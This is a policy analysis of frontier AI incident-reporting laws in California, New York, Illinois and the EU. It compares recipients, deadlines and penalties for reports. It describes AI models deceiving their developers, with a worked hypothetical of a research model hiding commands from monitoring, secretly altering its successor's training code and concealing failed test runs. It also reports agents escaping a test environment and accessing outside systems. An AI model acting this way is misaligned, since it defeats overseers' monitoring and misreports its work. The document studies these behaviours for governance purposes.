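# Federal, State and Foreign Filing of Frontier AI Reports: One Recipient or Several

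## What are frontier AI reports, and why might one be filed several times?

Developers of the most capable AI models use frontier AI reports to inform governments, and sometimes the public, about serious incidents with those models and about the risk of catastrophe from building and using them. Two kinds are confidential and go directly to a government office. A developer files an incident report after an event such as a model deceiving the company that runs it. An internal-use risk summary is due at regular intervals and covers the danger from a company's internal use of its own models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each adopted such reporting rules, but their reports go to different offices, so one event at one company can lead to several filings.

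American statutes call such a company a frontier developer and define the term by computing power. California's law, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later rounds of training on the same model count toward the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and large developers have heavier duties. New York uses the same two figures. A bill in Congress would keep the computing threshold but judge size partly by spending on AI, so a laboratory with high spending and low sales could count as large under one law but not another.

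An incident report is about a "critical safety incident". California and New York define the term almost identically, and four things qualify:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model), or theft or alteration of them, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model, if death or bodily injury results;
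- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Only the deception clause covers cases where nobody has yet come to harm, and it is probably the most important clause for models that never leave the company. The report can be short. It gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

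The internal-use risk summary is the less familiar document, and only large developers must file it. In California they must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The statute gives little detail about what the summary should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about internal models a developer should disclose. They propose a list under four headings (capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance), with questions such as how long models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. As the law stands, a developer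 could apparently answer those questions in its summary or merely state that the risk is low.

### Why governments ask about internal use

Most rules on AI models apply when a model is released. California's law, for instance, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. The requirement doesn't apply to a model that only the company's own staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that obligations apply mainly to external release and that governments lack basic visibility into what happens before it.

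The gap matters because companies use unreleased models for research, including research on the next model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced internal goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites these goals as a reason to settle whether European law covers this internal use. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from a model named Mythos Preview, according to company disclosures that Charnock and colleagues collected.

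The most detailed outside look at this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing and computing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The doubling is a central estimate. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the comparison included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research.

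A model that does research raises a concern besides speed, because it has access to the code, data and safety tests used to develop its successor. Charnock and colleagues explain that if such a model were misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend), or if an attacker had tampered with it, it could skew safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code or poison the successor's training data. Any of these could happen months before the successor's release, so people testing the released model would be looking for a fault that began with its predecessor.

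Publishing reports would be the simplest way to inform governments, but the details that would let an outsider judge the risk are often the ones a competitor would most like to have. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Confidential filing lets the government see such details without making them public, but much then depends on who in government reads them.

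### Duty, recipient and access

People who argue over "federal reporting" and "state reporting" tend to treat three questions as one: which government creates the duty to report, which office receives the report, and who may read it or sue if a developer fails to file.

Different bodies can create a reporting duty, receive the reports and enforce the duty. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, Congress would create the duty and an Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce would receive the reports. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive them, and could sue a developer for breaking the federal rule. A developer would file once, with one federal office, but officials in many states might still read the report and enforce the duty.

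Access can also vary between two documents in the same office. California's Office of Emergency Services receives both kinds of report and may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. That provision does not mention internal-use summaries, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the receiving office share both kinds with other governments. Neither state opens them to public records requests. A report may also lead to no action after it is received, and *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, calls it unclear what consequences California's incident reports will have.

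### Duplicate, divergent and split filings

"Filing several times" covers three situations, and they cause different problems.

Duplicate filings send the same content to several offices. The internal-use summary is a good example because California and New York describe it in almost the same words. A large developer could send one document to both California's emergency office and the new AI office inside New York's Department of Financial Services with little extra work. The filing schedules may still differ, because a developer that wants something other than a quarterly schedule need only notify California in writing but must get the office's agreement in New York.

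Divergent filings concern the same event or risk but differ in content, in the time allowed, or in when that time starts. Suppose that on the morning of Monday, February 1, 2027, engineers at a frontier developer establish that a model writing training code has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring system, in a way that meets the deception clause. New York allows 72 hours from that determination, or from the point at which the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief, so its report is due by Thursday morning at the latest. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its report is due by February 16. By then the engineers may know how the model hid its actions and for how long, and California would get a fuller report. Both states let a developer amend its first report, but these clauses don't require it to, so New York could be left with the less complete version.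 A cautious company could send both offices the same text on Thursday, which would make the filings duplicates, and the shortest deadline would then determine when every recipient gets its report.

Split filings leave each office with only some of the reports. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state. A model that a company trains and uses wholly in California would seem to fall outside it, so an incident with that model would be reported to California but not New York. Differing definitions can have the same effect. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident under either state's law, but it would be under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, which doesn't require injury. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also require a warning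 within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects ordinary reports.

A system for forwarding copies would eliminate most duplicate filings. Divergent filings will continue until legislators align the reporting deadlines and definitions. When filings are split, no single office has the whole record even if the developer has fully complied with the law, so the only remedy is for governments to share the information they hold.

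### Preemption, floors, ceilings and deeming provisions

Four legal terms describe how one government's rule can affect another's.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, so the state duty no longer applies. States can also preempt local law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California's frontier law overrides city and county rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

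A federal floor sets minimum requirements that states can exceed, for example by demanding a faster or fuller report. Under a federal ceiling, which sets the most that a state can require, states could not demand an extra report or a shorter deadline.

Under a deeming provision, a state's requirement remains in force, but a developer can meet it by meeting another government's requirement. California's law has such a provision for incident reports. The state office may designate a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer that declares its intent to follow that rule then complies with the state's by complying with the federal one. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law. The main practical difference from preemption is that the state still has a violation of its own to pursue.

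### One recipient or several

Governments can arrange filing in two broad ways. With a single point of receipt, a developer files once, with one office, regardless of who later sees the report. With parallel filing, it sends separate reports on the same event or risk to several governments. A single point of receipt does not have to be federal, since states could agree on a shared office without Congress. It can also serve several readers, since a federal office could forward everything it gets.

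The best argument for a single recipient is that one office could compare every developer's reports, all filed in the same format and under the same deadlines, and engineers handling an emergency would have to write only one account. Some people who otherwise favor state action support part of this argument. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) want states to try new policies but call harmonization across jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and treats the state laws as a possible blueprint for a federal law that would replace them.

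The best argument for parallel filing is that if one office is short of staff, misjudges a report or is pressured to ignore it, another office has the same report and its own duty to read it. Competent readers can reach different conclusions from the same material. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators, who had seen a private version of the company's August report, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. However, they disagreed with the company about whether those models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, which they thought plausible. METR had far more access than a state office would get from a quarterly summary, so the episode is better evidence for having a second well-informed reader than for sending the same summary to a second office.

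## What must a developer file with American governments today?

Three states have passed reporting laws for frontier developers, but only California's is in force until New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, negotiated a rewrite with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

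The three state laws share most of their wording. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the state's original article and replaced it with one that follows California's almost clause by clause. Illinois lawmakers used the same four categories of critical safety incident, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to the other two. The laws differ mainly in who receives the reports, how fast they are due, and what companies must do besides report. The table compares them as they stand in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), S. 8828 and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

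| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and also the attorney general |
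| Who must report incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | All frontier developers |
| What counts as an incident | Weight theft or tampering with injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control with injury; deception of the developer that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
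| Reporting clock | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Internal-use risk summary (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
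| Registration (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fees (large developers) | None | A share of the cost of running the law | A share of the cost of running the law |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | Same as New York |

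### Who must file and who can be fined

Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but in all three states the clause that lets the attorney general sue over a missing incident report applies only to large frontier developers. If a young laboratory had raised billions and trained a model above the computing threshold but sold almost nothing, it would break the law by failing to report that the model had deceived it. None of the three penalty clauses would apply to it, though an attorney general might find another statute to use. The gap matters particularly for internal use, because a company that keeps its best model for its own research may have little revenue.

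The fines are modest for a large developer. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that can face one. Bad publicity and trouble with regulators are probably stronger deterrents.

Unlike the California and Illinois laws, New York's also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Illinois applies a geographic limit like New York's to registration, but neither its incident-reporting clause nor California's has one. Read literally, the Illinois clause could require a report about a model used only inside an office in San Francisco. It is doubtful that Illinois could enforce this against a company with no presence in the state, though most large developers will have some presence there.

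### The offices that receive the reports

California and Illinois both chose their emergency management agencies to receive the reports. In California, developers file both incident reports and internal-use summaries through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The page belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which suggests that cybersecurity staff will see reports first, although the statute doesn't require that.

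New York chose its financial regulator to receive reports. The regulator's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is still small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that hire in late September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit, still hiring at the time, to pursue violations. Early reports may therefore reach people who are new to the job.

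Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to send incident reports directly to the attorney general, who can sue over them, as well as to the emergency agency. In New York, DIGIT must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general but can decide not to, and California's emergency office has a similar choice. A developer may therefore have to report one event to four offices in three states, unless the Illinois agency creates a single form that serves both Illinois recipients.

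### What the internal-use summary depends on

Under all three laws, a large developer must submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The obligation to carry out an assessment comes indirectly, from the safety framework that each large developer must write, publish and follow, rather than from that clause. The framework has to describe how the company assesses and manages the risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company whose framework commits it to one such assessment a year could comply with the law and have little to summarize in the other three quarters.

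Illinois's duty to send summaries begins on January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, because the statute sets no later date for it. The duty to have a framework begins a year later. During 2027, Illinois will therefore collect summaries of assessments that companies carry out voluntarily or because of California's and New York's laws.

None of the laws defines "internal use". Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggests that the phrase may refer to updates or modifications to a frontier model. On that reading, the summaries could leave out the case that matters most, a finished model that writes code and runs experiments for the company's researchers. But SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety measures before they use a model "extensively internally", and it lists a model circumventing oversight as a risk of internal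 use. Neither provision makes much sense if internal use only means editing the model. The broader reading seems right, but a developer that wanted to file less could cite the article in support of the narrow one.

The laws restrict what a developer can claim in a summary. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company described the risk from internal use as low in its summary and left out a run of episodes in which its model had evaded monitoring, the state could argue that the summary was misleading, but only if it learned of the episodes some other way.

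New York has more authority than the other two to ask for better summaries. Its law lets the office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, and gives information about what happens after an incident as an example. SB 53 gives California's emergency office the much narrower power to name federal standards that can substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. If the summaries that arrive in 2027 lack detail, New York could fix the problem by regulation, while California would probably need a new statute.

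### Registration, fees and audits

From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the rule covers developing and operating a model, it applies even to models the company has never released. The statement identifies the company, its offices in the state and its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The statement must also name three contact people, which could be the most useful part of the form during an incident. The company must renew the statement early if its ownership changes or the information in it changes materially.

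The penalty for failing to register is low. At $1,000 a day, a developer would owe $365,000 after a year, plus any unpaid fees. Those fees divide the cost of administering the law among the large developers, so each company's share will depend on how many register.

Registration also lets an office check for missing reports. New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the developers that have filed statements, and their staff can compare that list with the internal-use summaries they receive. SB 53 creates no such list, so California's office has to work out for itself which companies owe it a summary every quarter. It may struggle to tell a company that has nothing to report from one that has forgotten to file.

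Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The audit covers compliance with the section of the act containing the framework and the internal-use summaries, so for the first time someone outside the company will check whether those summaries were filed. Incident reporting is in a different section. The company's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor would look at incident reporting only to the extent that the company makes promises about it there.

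### Federal arrangements

The federal arrangements are voluntary, so they cannot oblige a developer to report an incident. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their major new models before and after release. The other arrangement is the federal review framework of June 2026. Testing centered on release is poorly suited to a model that may never be released.

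The federal government once required developers to report on models of this size. President Biden imposed the requirement in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the threshold in the Illinois law mirrors the one in that order. The federal reports covered training plans, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests, so even then developers had no general duty to tell the federal government when something went wrong.

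Congress does not appear to have replaced it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. Until something like the House's FRONTIER Act passes, federal law does not seem to require a company to file incident reports merely because it is a frontier developer. Federal rules written for other purposes, such as securities or cybersecurity, may still apply to particular events.

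### One Monday, three states

The earlier example of a model hiding its actions assumed that the conduct met the deception clause. In practice, deciding whether it does is the hard part. Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday, February 1, 2027, engineers at a large frontier developer find that a model they use for AI research has been running commands that don't appear in the company's monitoring logs. Nobody has been harmed, and no model weights have left the company's systems. The model runs partly on machines in New York, so that state's law also applies.

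If nobody is hurt, only the deception clause can apply. California chose this deliberately. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists, among the amendments to SB 53, a change that limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Engineers might reasonably say they had lost control of the model, but without harm the incident would not be reportable as a loss of control.

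The deception clause requires that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. A model that switched off the logging, or wrote a false account of what it had done, almost certainly deceived its developer, but a model whose commands were missing from the log because of a software bug did not. Many real cases will fall in between, such as when a model used a tool that the monitor didn't cover because the tool was faster, with no sign that it was avoiding the monitor. The words "to subvert" suggest that purpose matters, but the laws don't explain how to establish a model's purpose. Engineers would have to read any reasoning the model wrote down, rerun the task under different conditions, and make a judgment.

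There is an exception for behavior during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Ordinary research work doesn't qualify, and a test of something else probably doesn't either. If the company had been measuring how fast the model could write code when the model hid its actions, the test would not have been designed to elicit deception.

The last condition is the most difficult. The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, and the laws list a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause. The laws give no baseline for measuring the increase and don't quantify "materially".

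If the engineers find that the model hid changes to the code that trains the company's next model, the incident seems clearly reportable in all three states, since a model that secretly alters its successor's training may be creating a system its developer can't control. The duty to report is less clear if the model hid three failed test runs to make its progress report look better. The developer could say that cheating on a progress report has nothing to do with mass casualties. A critic could answer that the company was relying on its monitoring to catch far more dangerous conduct, and has just learned that the model can defeat it.

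The word "increased" creates a further problem, because it weakens the case for requiring a report from a company whose earlier assessment was more pessimistic. A developer that had already told regulators it expected its models to evade monitoring now and then could argue that the Monday discovery changed nothing. That would be much harder to argue if it had called such behavior very unlikely. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, and a court might well reject the argument, but the text does not rule it out.

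So the developer first decides whether an event must be reported, and a cautious developer would probably file even in an arguable case. The good-faith exception in these laws covers statements about risk, but not a company's mistaken decision that it has nothing to report. A report is also short and confidential, so filing an unnecessary one has little downside. But a company that doesn't report a purely internal event is unlikely to get caught, and some companies will take that into account.

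If the company decides that the event qualifies, its deadlines depend on when it first knew enough to reach that decision. The table shows the deadlines if the 9:00 finding was clear from the start, and how they change if one engineer already had the decisive facts at 17:00 the previous Friday.

| Recipient | Decisive facts first known Monday, February 1, at 9:00 | Decisive facts first known Friday, January 29, at 17:00 |
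|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | February 16 | February 13, if Friday counts as the discovery |
| New York's DIGIT | Thursday, February 4, at 9:00 | Monday, February 1, at 17:00, or Thursday at 9:00 if the Monday determination starts the clock |
| Illinois agency and attorney general | Thursday, February 4, at 9:00 | Monday, February 1, at 17:00 |

In the Friday version, the Illinois reports are due eight hours after the Monday meeting where everyone else hears the news. New York's law lists two starting points joined by "or" and doesn't specify which prevails when they differ. A regulator would presumably choose the earlier one, and a company that had missed the resulting deadline would argue for the later one. None of the laws addresses an alert that an automated monitor raises on Saturday night and nobody reads until Monday. This will happen more often as companies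 hand more of their monitoring to AI systems.

California's reporting period has a different weakness because it starts when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". A company could say that it discovered some odd behavior on February 1 but discovered a critical safety incident only when its investigation ended. If that was February 20, the report would be due on March 7. The reasonable-belief wording in New York and Illinois leaves much less room for this, since a company can have grounds for believing an incident occurred well before it finishes investigating.

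Each report would contain the few facts listed earlier, including the date and a plain description of the incident. The Illinois form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use, as the other two states' forms do, although Illinois's separate list of required disclosures omits this. A compliant description could be as brief as this: "Between January 18 and 29, a model used for internal research changed training code and removed the changes from monitoring logs. The company has suspended the model's access." The laws don't require the second sentence, the model's name, the permissions it had, or how the company found out. An official reading the description would know that something serious had happened but would have to call the company to learn much more.

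The 24-hour rule would not normally apply here, because nobody is in imminent danger. It might apply if the hidden commands had reached a hospital's network, and the developer would then have until 9:00 on Tuesday to alert the police or another suitable authority.

A state could still learn about the event if the company files nothing. In California, an employee whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents can report to the attorney general or a federal authority. The company may not retaliate if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that it has broken the law. Members of the public can also report through the California portal. The emergency office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

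Which states must receive a report also depends on the date of the discovery. If the engineers had made their discovery on Monday, December 7, 2026, the New York and Illinois laws would not yet have been in force, and the only state report would have gone to California, by December 22.

### Reports received so far

California's law has been in force for eleven months, so the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) should by now hold several rounds of internal-use summaries. Cal OES gives no count of these summaries or of incident reports on its portal page, and both are confidential. The first official figures should come from the annual incident summary that Cal OES must produce starting in 2027. Johnson (2025), a CalMatters reporter, notes that this summary will be anonymized, so the public won't learn which models were involved. It will also cover only incidents that Cal OES has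 reviewed, and the law doesn't require figures on internal-use summaries. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

A low incident count in California's first summary would be hard to interpret. It could mean that models rarely deceive their developers in dangerous ways, or that companies have decided such deception has not "materially increased" the risk.

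## What must the same developer file abroad?

The European Union appears to be the only foreign jurisdiction that requires the leading American developers to report serious incidents with their models. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had identified three models above the American threshold by May 2026 and about fifteen between the European and American thresholds. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used for training, so both counts are probably too low.

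A developer may have to make its first filing before a model is finished. Under Article 52 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

Article 55 then requires the developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities, so there may be more than one recipient even within the EU. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarizes the definition, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

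- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These harms can be far smaller than an American "catastrophe". If a chatbot's advice contributed to one user's death, the developer might well have to report it to the AI Office but not to California. But the list has no counterpart to the American deception clause.

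It is also unclear how severe an incident must be to count as "serious". The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems counts interference with fundamental rights only if it is large-scale and significant, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. But high-risk systems are a separate category that includes hiring and credit-scoring tools, and the guidance doesn't govern general-purpose models.

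### Deadlines and model reports in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into numbers. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with Article 55. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, which sets these deadlines for an initial report:

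| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Days after the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

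A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough to require an initial report. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Suppose a signatory learned on February 1, 2027 that its model had copied its own weights to an outside server. The initial report would be due by February 6, and the first update within four weeks of that filing. If the company resolved the incident on March 20, the final report would be due by May 19.

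The five-day category fits the Act poorly, because the Act's list of harms doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches and the Code gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own. A developer could therefore argue that a theft of weights that hurt nobody is not a serious incident. A signatory would struggle to defend that position, since the Code lists the event and the theft might count as serious harm to property. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* includes the criteria for reporting among the questions the Code leaves open.

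The nearest European equivalent of the internal-use risk summary is the Safety and Security Model Report. Signatories give it to the AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. They must update it at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. The report is much fuller than the American summary. The developer has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, provide all relevant test results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also has to describe how the model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how the company intends to use AI to develop it further over the next six months. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

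### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of the state laws.

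The EU also amended the Act in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and it opened a channel for whistleblowers.

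Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

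OpenAI's record suggests how a developer interprets "serious". It reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Outside researchers revealed that incident.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third episode, in which its agents took over a German-language website. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, understood a Commission spokesman to have confirmed a report about the website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted the same spokesman as saying only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the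 website takeover. Euractiv's account is probably right, since it is later and more specific, and the report the spokesman mentioned was probably the one about Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI formally reported one of the three episodes, which fits Euractiv's suggestion that the company reads the reporting duty narrowly.

### Models that never leave the company

The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Read literally, the exclusion fits few models better than one a company uses only to automate AI research. The drafters probably meant to cover experiments on an unfinished model rather than months of routine work by a finished one, but the wording doesn't distinguish between them.

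A broader duty has some support. Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code also covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But a recital only guides interpretation, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models the Act excludes.

How far the rules reach therefore depends on whether the model is already on the EU market. If it is, the developer's duties should continue when its own staff use the model. Under the Code, the most advanced versions of a model and versions with few safeguards count as part of the same model, so an in-house variant of a released model is probably covered too.

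The disputed case is a newly trained model that the company plans to release later. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the summer's breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the research exemption covers testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's case would be weakest for a new model that the company never intends to sell, which is also the model an outside government is likely to know least about.

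### Would Europe require a report if nobody was hurt?

All three American states would probably require a report on the model that hid its changes to training code from the company's monitoring. The EU would not, even if the same model were on sale in Europe, because none of the four harms has occurred. This is true however the dispute over internal use is settled.

The answer could change if the facts were somewhat different. If the hidden changes had ruined a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, the company might have suffered serious harm to its own property, and the definition doesn't require the property to belong to someone else. If the model had stolen passwords to get at the training code, a signatory would have to consider whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach. Leaving commands out of a log does not seem to amount to such a breach.

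The AI Office might still learn of the event, but later and in a different document. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Secretly altering the training of a more capable model plausibly qualifies. Hennis points out that near misses appear in the Code but not in the Act. They don't require their own report, but if this model or a similar one is on the market, a near miss that materially undermines a signatory's case that the risks are acceptable can oblige it to update its Model Report. The signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" to write the update and must share it within five business days of approving it.

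The European definition depends on the harm an event has already caused, while the American deception clause depends on what the event shows about future risk. The American approach seems better suited to AI that does AI research, because harm from sabotaged training may not appear until after the next model's release. The European test works better for other events, such as a single death or the theft of model weights, which the state laws may not require developers to report.

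A cautious company could report to the AI Office anyway. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is uncertain whether this will hold in practice.

### South Korea, China and the OECD

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that serve the Chinese public to report illegal content, but exempt research not offered to the public there. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to network operators in China. These duties matter to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, but the leading American laboratories generally don't offer their models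 in mainland China, so they would rarely owe a report.

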